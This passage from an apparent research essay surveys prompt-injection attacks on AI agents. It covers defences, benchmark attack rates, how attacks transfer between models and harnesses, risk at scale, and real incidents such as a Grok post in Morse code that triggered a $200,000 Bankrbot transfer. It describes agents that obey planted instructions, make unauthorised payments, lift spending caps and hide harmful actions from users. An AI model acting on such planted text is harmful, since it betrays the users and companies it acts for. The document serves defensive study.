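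1. A language model lists the permissions that the file requests, such as reading an archive or connecting to a server.
2. The agent does a sample task in a sandbox with all of them.
3. It repeats the task several times, each time without one of the permissions.
4. If the finished code passes the same tests both ways, the missing permission was unnecessary, and Aletheia flags the file.

Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious files in a public collection and wrongly flagged 3 of 85 harmless ones, at an average cost of $0.22 per file. It needs good tests for the sample task, and an attacker who knew the method could make the harmful step necessary, for example by changing the code so it does not run without the attacker's package.

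Rule-based command approval suits agents that repair cloud systems. Shah suggests letting the agent read freely, asking a person before it changes infrastructure, and blocking shell commands and changes to access rights. This should stop most of the *LogJack* attacks, though Shah did not test it. It would also leave the agent unable to make many repairs alone. A second model can judge commands that no rule covers, though it will miss some dangerous ones, as Anthropic's reviewer did. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* describes ContextCov, which turns the rules in AGENTS.md into checks outside the model and raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3%. The rules have to come from someone trustworthy, because ContextCov would also enforce any rule an attacker had written.

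For memory, the harness can store each entry with a label showing where it came from, as FIDES does for data within a session. A claim from a web page would then still count as untrusted weeks later, and could not authorise a payment. The difficulty is that agents save summaries, and a summary is only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy source. If a summary draws on ten items and each has a 10% chance of coming from outside, the chance that the summary is untrusted is

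1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Most of the memory would soon be unable to authorise anything. Saving short facts separately would slow this down but lose some context.

Filters between agents have the best results of any defence here, but only for narrow subjects. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) describes two such filters. The first converts each incoming message into fixed fields, such as a room type and a price per night. Ordinary code checks every field and replaces names with labels like "hotel_1", so the message cannot carry a persuasive argument. The second makes the user's data less specific before the assistant sees it, for example by replacing a home address with "the Paris area". On the *ConVerse* benchmark, the two filters cut GPT-5's rate of harmful actions from 60.4% to 3.4% and its privacy leaks from 84.7% to 10.2%, with little or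 no loss in the quality of its plans. The rules came partly from conversations in the same benchmark, so these figures may overstate the protection. A false price would still pass, and requests between coding agents are too varied to fit a fixed set of fields.

### One build file and three kinds of trust

Suppose a project's build file contains an instruction to install a new package. If the harness assigns trust by channel, the agent can follow instructions in build files but not, for example, in issues. If it assigns trust by author, the agent can follow only instructions that a maintainer wrote or reviewed. If it assigns trust by action, the harness disregards the source and checks the installation itself, for instance by allowing only listed packages in fixed versions and asking a person about anything else.

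| Who added the line | Package | Trust by channel | Trust by author | Trust by action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer | Genuine | Installs | Installs | Installs if listed, otherwise asks |
| Stranger, not yet reviewed | Genuine | Installs | Waits for review | Installs if listed, otherwise asks |
| Stranger, not yet reviewed | Harmful | Installs | Waits for review | Asks |
| Thief using a maintainer's account | Harmful | Installs | Installs | Asks |

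Trust by channel is the weakest, because an attacker only has to get instructions into a file the agent trusts. Trust by author stops strangers but not someone using a stolen account, or harmful changes that a careless reviewer misses. Only trust by action can interrupt someone using a stolen account, but it relies on a person who may approve actions out of habit. An automatic check can help that person. GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026) describes one that, by default, compares new packages against a database of known security problems. A newly published harmful package would not be in the database, and its installation script may already have run before the check, so the agent should install new packages in a sandbox with no secrets.

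For commands like this, I would expect action checks to do most of the work, with authorship reducing the number of questions.

Authorship matters more for instructions about how to write code, because a planted rule to use weak encryption leads only to ordinary file edits, which no list of permitted actions would catch.

### What would settle the question

Researchers could test the same agent on the same repositories under each kind of trust, alone and in combination, against attackers who know the rules and choose where to plant text. The attacks should include stolen maintainer accounts, harmful packages that the code depends on, bad design rules, and theft of secrets. The ordinary tasks should often require new packages and advice from strangers, because strict rules hinder the agent most on those tasks. Some attacks should plant a memory in one session and use it in another.

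The results should show how many attacks cause harm, how many jobs the agent finishes and how often it has to ask a person. If action checks in a sandbox stopped nearly all the harm and the agent seldom had to ask, developers would have little reason to track who wrote each line. If bad design rules still got through, developers would also need to track authorship, at least for the files that tell agents how to write code.

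## Do results from one deployment hold in another?

A company choosing a defence usually has to rely on tests that other people ran on other agents. The clerk's employer can find attack success rates for coding agents and simulated offices, but probably none for its own mailbox assistant. How useful those rates are depends on what the employer wants to carry over:

- a model's robustness from one channel to another, such as from code to screenshots;
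- a defence from one channel to another, such as from chat messages to files;
- an attack from one model to another;
- an attack success rate from one harness to another.

### One model in different channels

Claude Opus 4.6 appears to be far more resistant in some channels than in others. In February 2026, Anthropic published tests in which Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, attacked it in coding environments and on a graphical interface. These are the success rates with extended thinking and no added safeguards:

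| Model | Coding, one attempt | Coding, within 200 | Graphical interface, one attempt | Graphical interface, within 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.3% | 10.0% | 28.0% | 78.6% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 18.3% | 70.0% | 41.8% | 92.9% |

Anthropic used a stronger attacker in its graphical-interface test of Opus 4.6 because Opus 4.5 had resisted every attack in the earlier version of the test. Opus 4.6 also resisted every attack in that version, so changing the attacker on the same interface raised its 200-attempt attack success rate from 0% to 78.6%. VentureBeat described the results as the same attack moved to a graphical interface, which leaves out the change of attacker. Anthropic also says that the scenarios were simplified and that the agent could always find the planted text.

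The channel may still matter. When Opus 4.6 used standard thinking, the earlier attacker succeeded in 7.1% of graphical scenarios within 200 attempts, while Shade never succeeded in coding. But both tests were small. The 200-attempt success rates are all multiples of 1/14 on the graphical interface and 1/40 in coding, which suggests 14 and 40 scenarios. Success in 11 of 14 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of about 52% to 92%, and success in none of 40 with a true rate of up to about 7%.

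Later coding results are hard to compare with these. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, quotes attack success rates from an Anthropic system card of 2.09% for Opus 4.8 and 0.41% for Fable 5, with 200 attempts per scenario. Either Opus 4.8 was less resistant than Opus 4.6 or Anthropic had made the test harder. Anthropic says that Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 in coding, computer use and browser use.

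The Gray Swan competition gives a broader comparison, because people attacked 13 models in three settings under the same rules. They succeeded in 4.8% of attempts in tool use, 3.1% in computer use and 2.5% in coding. Across all settings, the rate for each model ranged from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models were about twice as vulnerable in computer use as in tool use, even though the average rate was higher in tool use. The average therefore does not show which setting is most dangerous for a particular model.

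The scenarios also differed between channels, with 18 for tool use, 15 for coding and 8 for computer use. Dziemian and colleagues built the coding scenarios from real transcripts and suggest that models may have resisted these better because their safety training included similar material.

These rates leave out many harmful actions, because in most scenarios an attack counted as successful only if it also stayed hidden from the user. A judge model scored the agent's final reply on criteria such as whether it mentioned the planted instruction. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed these criteria in about 53% of those cases. Opus 4.5's reply passed in 24% of the cases where it took the harmful action. Without the concealment rule, the success rate would have been roughly twice as high for Gemini and four times as high for Opus 4.5. The rule makes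 sense for a user who reads every reply and can undo the damage, but an employer whose agent makes payments overnight should count every harmful action.

### INFUSE and defences on the command line

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that work through the command line. The benchmark has 40 tasks, such as fixing bugs, organising files and deploying software. The harness, Mini-SWE-Agent, lets the model issue one shell command per turn inside an isolated container. The 56 attacks are designed to steal data, alter it, gain extra privileges, disable safeguards or install malicious software. Their instructions appear in file names, file contents, configuration files, archives and command output.

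Across 19 models and 26,220 runs without a defence, the average attack success rate was 19.6%. Rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but Sonnet's figure is misleading because a spending limit cut its runs short. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 26.3% of the time, and the model still completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs. It often treated planted instructions as necessary steps in the job. No model refused in more than 1% of runs.

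The researchers then tested defences on five models, using 20 attacks and up to 10 of the tasks on which agents were most vulnerable:

| Defence | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Llama Guard, a chat-safety classifier | 44.0% |
| Qwen Guard, a chat-safety classifier | 43.8% |
| Rewriting outside text as neutral facts | 41.9% |
| Labels around outside text, with a warning | 25.7% |
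| Repeated instruction to follow only the user's task | 14.3% |

The comparison is rough because the last three defences did not cover all the same tasks for every model, but the gap between the classifiers and the explicit instruction is large. Developers built these classifiers to catch unsafe conversations, and an INFUSE attack may be only a one-line instruction in a project file to lower a version number.

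INFUSE's labels around outside text worked much better than similar delimiters did on AgentDojo. INFUSE also repeats a warning after every block of text, which may explain part of the difference.

The explicit instruction has worked in another harness too. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a short policy that tells the agent to treat tool results as data. In the company's own harness, Mirror, the policy cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo's tasks from 3.1% to 0.3% for its Beam model, from 32.5% to 5.2% for GPT-OSS-120B and from 43.4% to 1.1% for Inkling 1T. It had little effect on how many ordinary tasks the models completed.

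Both tests used fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues' search program usually beat a related defence that repeats the user's request after outside text. When Gray Swan used Shade to attack Beam in other harnesses, persistent search found a working attack in most scenarios. The instruction can also make an agent less useful. On INFUSE, it lowered task completion by 16.9 percentage points for Gemma-3-12B, though it raised it by 42.4 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Adding the instruction takes almost no effort, so a developer should try it, but measure its effect on the model in use.

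### Rules without named tools

Defences outside the model were harder to adapt to the command line. Progent normally checks calls to named tools, so for INFUSE, Nguyen and colleagues had to break each shell command into parts and compare these with a list of permitted operations derived from the user's task. They also built a "CaMeL-style" defence, which checks where commands send data against a policy fixed in advance but lacks CaMeL's interpreter and quarantined model.

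These are the attack success rates on 200 combinations of task and attack:

| Model | No defence | CaMeL-style | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% |

Neither defence clearly reduced attack success for any model. Progent also cut task completion by 64% to 75% for three of the four models with utility results. The rise for Sonnet 4.6 is too large to be due to chance, but its cause is unclear.

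The scoring may understate the protection. A judge model reads the agent's reasoning and actions, and is instructed to count an attack as successful if any action serves the attacker's goal. If the agent tries to upload a private key and Progent blocks the command, the judge may still record a success. Checking whether the key left the computer would be a fairer test. Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own adaptations, so the results do not contradict the guarantees of the original systems. The results do show that a developer cannot assume a policy system will work in a harness where one tool can do everything.

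Meta SecAlign needed no such adaptation, because its defence is in the model's weights. On 400 combinations, it cut attack success from 25.8% to 11.5% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 29.6% to 7.8% for the 70-billion-parameter one. This is good evidence that its training on text tasks helps on the command line, at least against fixed attacks. The larger model did less well in the Gray Swan competition, where people could revise their attacks. After several thousand attempts, successful attacks became more frequent, possibly because participants had found an approach they could reuse.

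### The same attack in another harness

Mini-SWE-Agent is a research harness, so Nguyen and colleagues also tried some of the attacks in two commercial harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Both give the model a set of separate tools instead of a single command line. They replayed 456 attacks that had worked in Mini-SWE-Agent, keeping the model and task the same, and 102 (22.4%) worked again.

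That figure is not the attack success rate of Claude Code or Codex CLI, because it leaves out every attack that had failed in Mini-SWE-Agent. Some of those might work in a new harness, for example because it shows the model a file that the old one did not. Let a be the success rate in the old harness, t the share of its successful attacks that work in the new one, and u the share of its failed attacks that do. The success rate in the new harness is

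a·t + (1 − a)·u

Attacks succeeded against GPT-4o-mini 46.5% of the time, and 18.9% of those successful attacks also worked when replayed in Claude Code. The overall success rate in Claude Code would be 8.8% if none of the attacks that failed against GPT-4o-mini worked there, and 19.5% if one in five did. The replay did not measure how often those failed attacks work in Claude Code, so we cannot tell from it which rate is closer to the truth.

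Part of the drop may be due to chance. An attack that works half the time can enter the set after one successful run, then fail in about half of its replays even if nothing changes. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed.

Some attacks may also have failed because the agent struggled to complete tasks at all. With GPT-4o-mini, Claude Code completed only 20.5% of users' tasks during the replay. With Gemini 3 Flash, it completed 62.2%, and 35.7% of the attacks worked again, the highest rate for any pairing of harness and model. Neither harness was clearly safer. Of the 90 attacks replayed in both with GPT-4o-mini, 22.2% worked in Claude Code and 17.8% in Codex CLI, a difference that could easily be chance.

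Using the same benchmark does not make results from different deployments comparable. Reflection AI kept the tasks, tools and standard attack of AgentDojo and AgentDyn, but warns that its scores are not directly comparable with public ones because Mirror runs the agent. Mirror also cuts tool results to 2,000 characters. Even within Mirror, the same attack succeeded against the open model Muse Glimmer in 3.0% of cases on AgentDojo's tasks and 17.0% on AgentDyn's.

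### The same attack on another model

Attacks that beat a robust model usually work on weaker ones, but the reverse is rare. Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks from the competition and ran them against all 13 of its models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on every other model, at rates of 44% to 81%. Those that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL worked in 0% of runs with Opus 4.5 and 1% with Sonnet 4.5, but in 25% to 64% with more vulnerable models. CAISI, the US government centre that helped with the analysis, highlights the same pattern in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

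An attacker with the resources to practise on a robust model can therefore expect the resulting attacks to work on many others. A defender who tests a robust model only with attacks developed on weaker ones will overestimate its security. The competition's public dataset is an extreme case. It contains 95 attacks that beat Qwen3 VL, and the organisers chose them because none had worked on any closed model. A company that used them to test one of those closed models would probably get an attack success rate near zero, but it would not learn how well the model resists stronger attacks.

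The same problem affects the averages. The 2,679 attacks include 344 that had succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5's overall rate of 2.5% therefore mostly reflects attacks that people had found against weaker models.

Some attacks needed very little change to work elsewhere. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical texts that presented the agent's situation as a simulation with a fake control panel. Together, they succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, though not necessarily with any one version working in all 21 scenarios.

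Attack strategies carried over less well between tool use, coding and computer use. Only one, hiding a harmful shell command among harmless ones, was among the three most successful in more than one of these settings.

A model's general ability is a poor guide to its resistance to prompt injection. In the competition, models with higher scores on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, had slightly lower attack success rates, but the correlation was weak (−0.31) and could be due to chance. Nguyen and colleagues found a similarly weak correlation (−0.28) with another knowledge test.

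### What the laboratories publish

Anthropic gives separate results for coding, graphical interfaces and browsers, usually with and without safeguards. OpenAI's most detailed results come from its own attacker, GPT-Red. Willison (2026) notes that the GPT-5.6 system card has only a short section on prompt injection. Google's account of Chrome's safeguards gives no attack success rates.

Nobody can rank these companies by comparing their own figures. Reflection AI points out that OpenAI trained GPT-Red against its own models, while Gray Swan trained Shade's prompt-injection attacker against Claude. The figures also count different things. For Opus 4.6 in a browser, Anthropic reports that attacks succeeded in 0.29% of attempts but 2.06% of scenarios in the same runs. A company that published only the per-attempt rate would look about seven times safer than one that published only the per-scenario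 rate.

The nearest thing to a fair ranking comes from a Gray Swan benchmark in the Opus 5 system card, which covers several companies' models. Schneier quotes these success rates within 15 attempts:

| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
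| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

GPT-5.6's perfect record against the older attacks from the first Gray Swan competition is consistent with these figures. The table is strong evidence that the Claude models resist this benchmark's attacks better. It does not rank finished products, which may add protections such as OpenAI's Safe Url.

Independent competitions could provide fairer comparisons. Reflection AI lists further rounds of Gray Swan's competition throughout 2026, most recently in August. In the first round, the organisers asked companies to turn off their filters, so the results apply to models without their usual protection. Reflection AI and other laboratories are sponsoring a newer three-week bounty that targets production harnesses, so its results should be more useful to companies that buy a complete agent.

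### What a published rate should include

A published rate should identify the model, harness, channel and safeguards, as well as what the attacker knew and how many attempts the attacker had. Some less obvious details also make a large difference:

| Detail | Example of its effect |
|---|---|
| Reasoning setting | On a Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 21.7% of the time within 100 attempts with extended thinking, and 14.8% without it |
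| Choice of tasks | On INFUSE, average attack success ranged from 4.6% for an image-processing task to 51.6% for a technical-writing task |
| Grading method | INFUSE's main judge model missed 24 of 60 successful attacks that people had identified |
| Ordinary task completion | Attacks on Nemotron 3 Ultra succeeded only 4.6% of the time on AgentDyn's tasks in Mirror, but it completed just 21.7% of the ordinary tasks |
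| False alarms | Anthropic's updated browser safeguards for Opus 4.6 let slightly more attacks through, but raised 15 times fewer false alarms in real use |

The date of a test also matters. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 less than six weeks after Opus 5, so a customer who always uses the newest model may have to repeat it within weeks.

Until better evidence is available, developers should treat a successful attack on a similar agent as a warning, and a low attack success rate as a reason to run their own test. A rule enforced by ordinary software, such as a list of registered accounts, is easier to carry over to another deployment if it checks a named action. But an attacker can avoid that check if the agent can also reach the bank through a browser or a shell command.

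### An experiment on transfer

Researchers could give several models the same job in several harnesses and plant the same harmful goal in each channel. For the purchasing clerk, the goal might be a payment to an unknown account, and the instruction to make it could appear in an email, a web page, a screenshot or a log file. They would test every combination with no defence, with an explicit instruction, with a trained model and with rules outside the model.

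The researchers should replay failed attacks as well as successful ones, and repeat each attack several times in its original harness to measure the effect of chance. They should then give new attackers the same number of attempts to adapt to each combination. Software should record whether the payment went through, so that a blocked attempt does not count as a success.

The results would also show how to predict a defence's effect in a new setting. On INFUSE's harder tasks, the explicit instruction cut attack success by 43.9 percentage points. The same cut is impossible on the full benchmark, where the average attack success rate is only 19.6%. That rate would fall to 4.8% if the instruction cuts attack success by the same proportion everywhere, or to 2.8% if it cuts the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by the same factor.

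The odds version gives a simple model to test:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = model + channel + harness + defence

The researchers estimate each term on the right from the combinations they have tested. They could fit the model to most of the results and use it to predict the rest. If the predictions were accurate, a company could estimate its own risk from published tests of each part. If they were often badly wrong, for example because a defence worked in email but not in screenshots, the company would have to test its complete agent.

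## Is a low but non-zero rate of successful attack acceptable?

Even the most resistant models fall for some attacks, so a company that deploys an agent has to decide how much risk to accept. Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, called the 11.2% success rate of attacks on Anthropic's browser extension "a catastrophic failure rate". He found it hard to imagine that such a product could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. Elsewhere, he points out that a single successful theft is enough to expose someone's private data. He also doubts that ordinary users can judge the risk well enough to protect themselves.

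By June 2026, Willison's advice was narrower. Commenting on a test in which 6,000 attempts had failed, he still recommended against deploying a system where an attack could do irreversible damage. If those attempts were a random sample of all attacks, the true success rate would be below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence. But he worried about a more sophisticated attacker, whom such a sample would not represent.

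The laboratories treat prompt injection as a risk to manage. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares it to online scams, which nobody expects to eliminate. OpenAI aims to find new attacks before outsiders do, defend against them quickly and keep making attacks harder to carry out. It also advises users to keep the agent logged out of sites it does not need and to give it specific tasks. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise writes that the problem needs continuing work. In a November 2025 post, Anthropic said that even a 1% success rate was a meaningful risk, and extended its browser agent to all Max subscribers.

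The UK's National Cyber Security Centre agrees with the laboratories that the risk may never disappear, but gives stricter advice about what to build. The centre's David C tells developers to assume that an attacker could directly use every tool the agent has. He recommends that a model processing someone's text have no more privileges than that person. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. He fears a repeat of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after developers had built databases into many websites without protecting them.

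Schneier said in response to the Opus 5 results that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A reader replied that the impossibility is unproven, because a future architecture might keep instructions and data apart. A future architecture would not help a company choosing an agent today.

### What 0.2% means at scale

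A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time in the benchmark that Schneier quotes. If attackers reach a million sessions and try once in each, that rate gives 2,000 compromised sessions. With fifteen attempts in each, the 2.0% rate gives 20,000. The expected loss is

N · a · p · L

where N is the number of sessions, a is the share in which the agent meets an attack, p is the success rate, and L is the average loss from a successful attack. Model training and filters reduce p. Limits on what the agent can reach reduce L, which can vary far more than p does. The losses per compromise below are assumptions, chosen to show the effect:

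| Agent | Loss per compromise | Loss from 2,000 compromises |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises public pages, with no logins or private data | $1 of wasted time | $2,000 |
| Makes purchases of up to $50 | $50 | $100,000 |
| Pays suppliers from a company account | $10,000 | $20 million |

The same 0.2% rate could be acceptable for the first agent but far too high for the third. Anthropic applied this reasoning in August 2025, when it blocked its browser extension from financial sites. A spending cap also reduces L, but only if the agent cannot change it. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that nine of ten frontier models tested at Cornell Tech and Yale lifted users' spending caps.

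An average loss also means different things to large and small companies. At a success rate of 0.2%, a business with 1,000 attacked sessions a year has an 86% chance of at least one compromise, and a business with 50 has about a 10% chance. Banks can tolerate card fraud because they measure it, spread the cost over many customers and reverse some of the payments. A clinic cannot undo a leak of patient records by its agent, even if the average loss across all clinics is low.

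The comparison with fraud is also weak because p can rise suddenly. In July 2026, Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 very hard to inject successfully (quoted in Willison, 2026). A month later, according to Willison (2026), the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* an attack on Claude Code's auto mode that worked 80% of the time. Auto mode was also on when Opus 5 resisted every attack in Anthropic's browser test. The two results do not conflict, because coding is a different setting. But a company that had planned for 2,000 compromises per million attacks would face 800,000 until somebody fixed the flaw.

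### Planted instructions on the public web

Attackers have started planting instructions on real websites. In April 2026, Google published a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. Google searched for known prompt-injection phrases, used Gemini to assess whether each one was out of place, and had people check the results. Most of the raw matches were harmless articles about prompt injection. The real cases were mainly pranks, advice to AI summarisers, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away. A few were meant to steal data or delete files, but these looked like amateur experiments. Malicious cases increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though Google does not give the number of pages.

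*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* reports planted instructions on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 archive, or about 8 in every million. Site operators had written about four-fifths of the instructions. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained planted text. When asked to summarise a sample of the affected pages, small models followed the planted text in 4.2% of runs and closed commercial models in 0.6%.

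Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* describes more hostile pages. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells protection against these attacks, and it found the pages through the company's own monitoring data. Instructions to destroy data made up 14.2% of its detections, and unauthorised transactions 6.2%. One prompt told agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. Another, on a page selling fake military glasses, told AI advertisement checkers to approve the page. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a deployed checker. It grades severity by what the attacker wanted, so an order to delete a database counts as critical even if no agent obeyed it.

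The security company Zscaler looked for victims as well as malicious pages. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes a site disguised as the home of a Python library, with instructions for agents to pay a small licence fee in cryptocurrency. The attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none matched the amount requested on the site. In Zscaler's sandbox, 4 of 26 models paid.

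*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), which Schneier co-wrote, examined 36 studies and incidents. At least 21 of them went through four or more of seven attack stages, which include gaining entry, persisting in memory, spreading to other systems and doing the final damage. The number of cases rose from 3 in 2023 to 21 in 2025 and early 2026, but part of that rise may be because more researchers were looking. The list includes both criminal attacks and demonstrations such as EchoLeak, which had no known victims.

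| Source | How it found cases | Harm it confirmed | What the method misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Phrase search of a web archive, then checks by a model and people | None | Most social media, pages behind logins, unusual wording |
| *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* | Phrase search of the same archive and two internet-scanning services, then manual checks | None outside its own tests | Pages that show planted text only to AI agents, pages behind logins, text in other languages |
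| Unit 42 | The company's monitoring data | No confirmed success against advertisement checkers | Whether agents obeyed the other pages |
| Zscaler | Investigation of live sites and an attacker's wallet | No payment of the requested amount | Other wallets and other kinds of harm |
| Brodt and colleagues | Prominent published studies and incidents | Not counted separately | Attacks that nobody published |

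None of the web searches covers private email, which is how the supplier's message reaches the purchasing clerk.

### Money that did go missing

Some attacks have caused financial losses. Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message* describes one from May 2026. Bankrbot, an agent that moves cryptocurrency, had created a wallet for the X account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. An attacker sent that wallet a membership token that gave it wider transfer rights, then got Grok to decode a payment order hidden in Morse code and post the result. Bankrbot treated Grok's post as a command and transferred tokens worth about $200,000.

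An ordinary software block could have prevented the theft. Bankr had once blocked commands from Grok's replies but did not carry the block over into its latest version, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok*. Bankr restored the block afterwards, and the developer said that 80% of the money had been returned.

Later that month, Bankr lost at least $170,000 from 14 wallets and promised to compensate users in full, according to The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach*. The article attributes this to the same link between Grok and Bankrbot, but that explanation comes from a post by Bankrbot itself, so the cause is less certain than the loss.

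The clearest losses involve cryptocurrency, perhaps because anyone can see a transfer on a public blockchain. An agent that forwards a confidential email leaves no public trace.

### Why are there so few recorded losses?

Defences may be working, attackers may not have tried hard yet, or victims may not have noticed.

Attackers' lack of effort alone could explain the small number of losses on the public web. Suppose that agents carry out a million sessions and read ten random pages in each. If 8 pages per million contain planted instructions, the agents would meet them about 80 times. Fewer than one session would go wrong if the agents obeyed as often as the closed models did in the summarising tests, and only three or four would at the small models' rate. The estimate is rough, because agents do not visit random pages and the tests did not use complete agents. But it shows that losses could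 be this rare even with mediocre defences. Google suggests that attackers have made little effort because attacks used to be difficult and a hijacked AI system often could not carry out the harmful action reliably. It expects more and better attacks as agents become more capable and attackers automate their own work.

Defences are probably one reason that few attacks succeed. Most of the models in Zscaler's test refused to pay, and closed models rarely followed the instructions that researchers had collected from the web. But these attacks were mostly crude, and skilled people have successfully attacked every model in public competitions. The low rates are therefore better evidence of protection against the attacks now found on web pages than against a determined attacker.

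Unnoticed compromises are the hardest to rule out. Zscaler's Amit Banker suspects that the fake library's operator asked for only a few dollars to avoid triggering fraud alerts or exceeding an agent's spending limit. An attacker who wants information has even more reason to stay hidden. For agents that read company email, there is too little public evidence to tell whether defences are good, attacks are few or detection is poor.

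A period without incidents can also make companies careless. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) discusses an essay by Rehberger that applies Diane Vaughan's idea that organisations come to treat ignoring a safety rule as normal when they suffer no harm from it. Some people partly blame this pattern for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. A year without an incident may therefore lead a company to give its agents more access, which increases the damage the first successful attack can do.

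### Incident reports that count exposure

Settling the question would take more than a list of incidents, because ten compromises would be a 1% success rate among 1,000 attacked sessions but 0.001% among a million. A useful report would therefore give the total number of sessions, the number in which the agent encountered planted instructions, the number of compromises, and what each compromised agent could access. These counts would help show whether compromises were rare because attackers were not trying hard or because the defences were working.

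Companies would also have to estimate how many compromises they miss. They could stage harmless attacks on their own agents without warning the staff who monitor them. If the staff noticed 40 of 100 staged compromises and found 10 real ones, the true number of real compromises would be around 25, or higher if real attackers hide better than the testers.

David C already advises companies to keep the records this would require, including the model's full input and output and its tool calls, including any that failed. Failed calls matter because attackers usually have to refine an attack, and the records may include their early attempts. His post does not ask companies to report what they find, and none of the counts above comes from mandatory reporting. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to notify a regulator of many personal-data breaches, whatever the cause. It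 does not require them to count failed attacks or exposed sessions, so those notifications alone could not show how often attacks on agents succeed.
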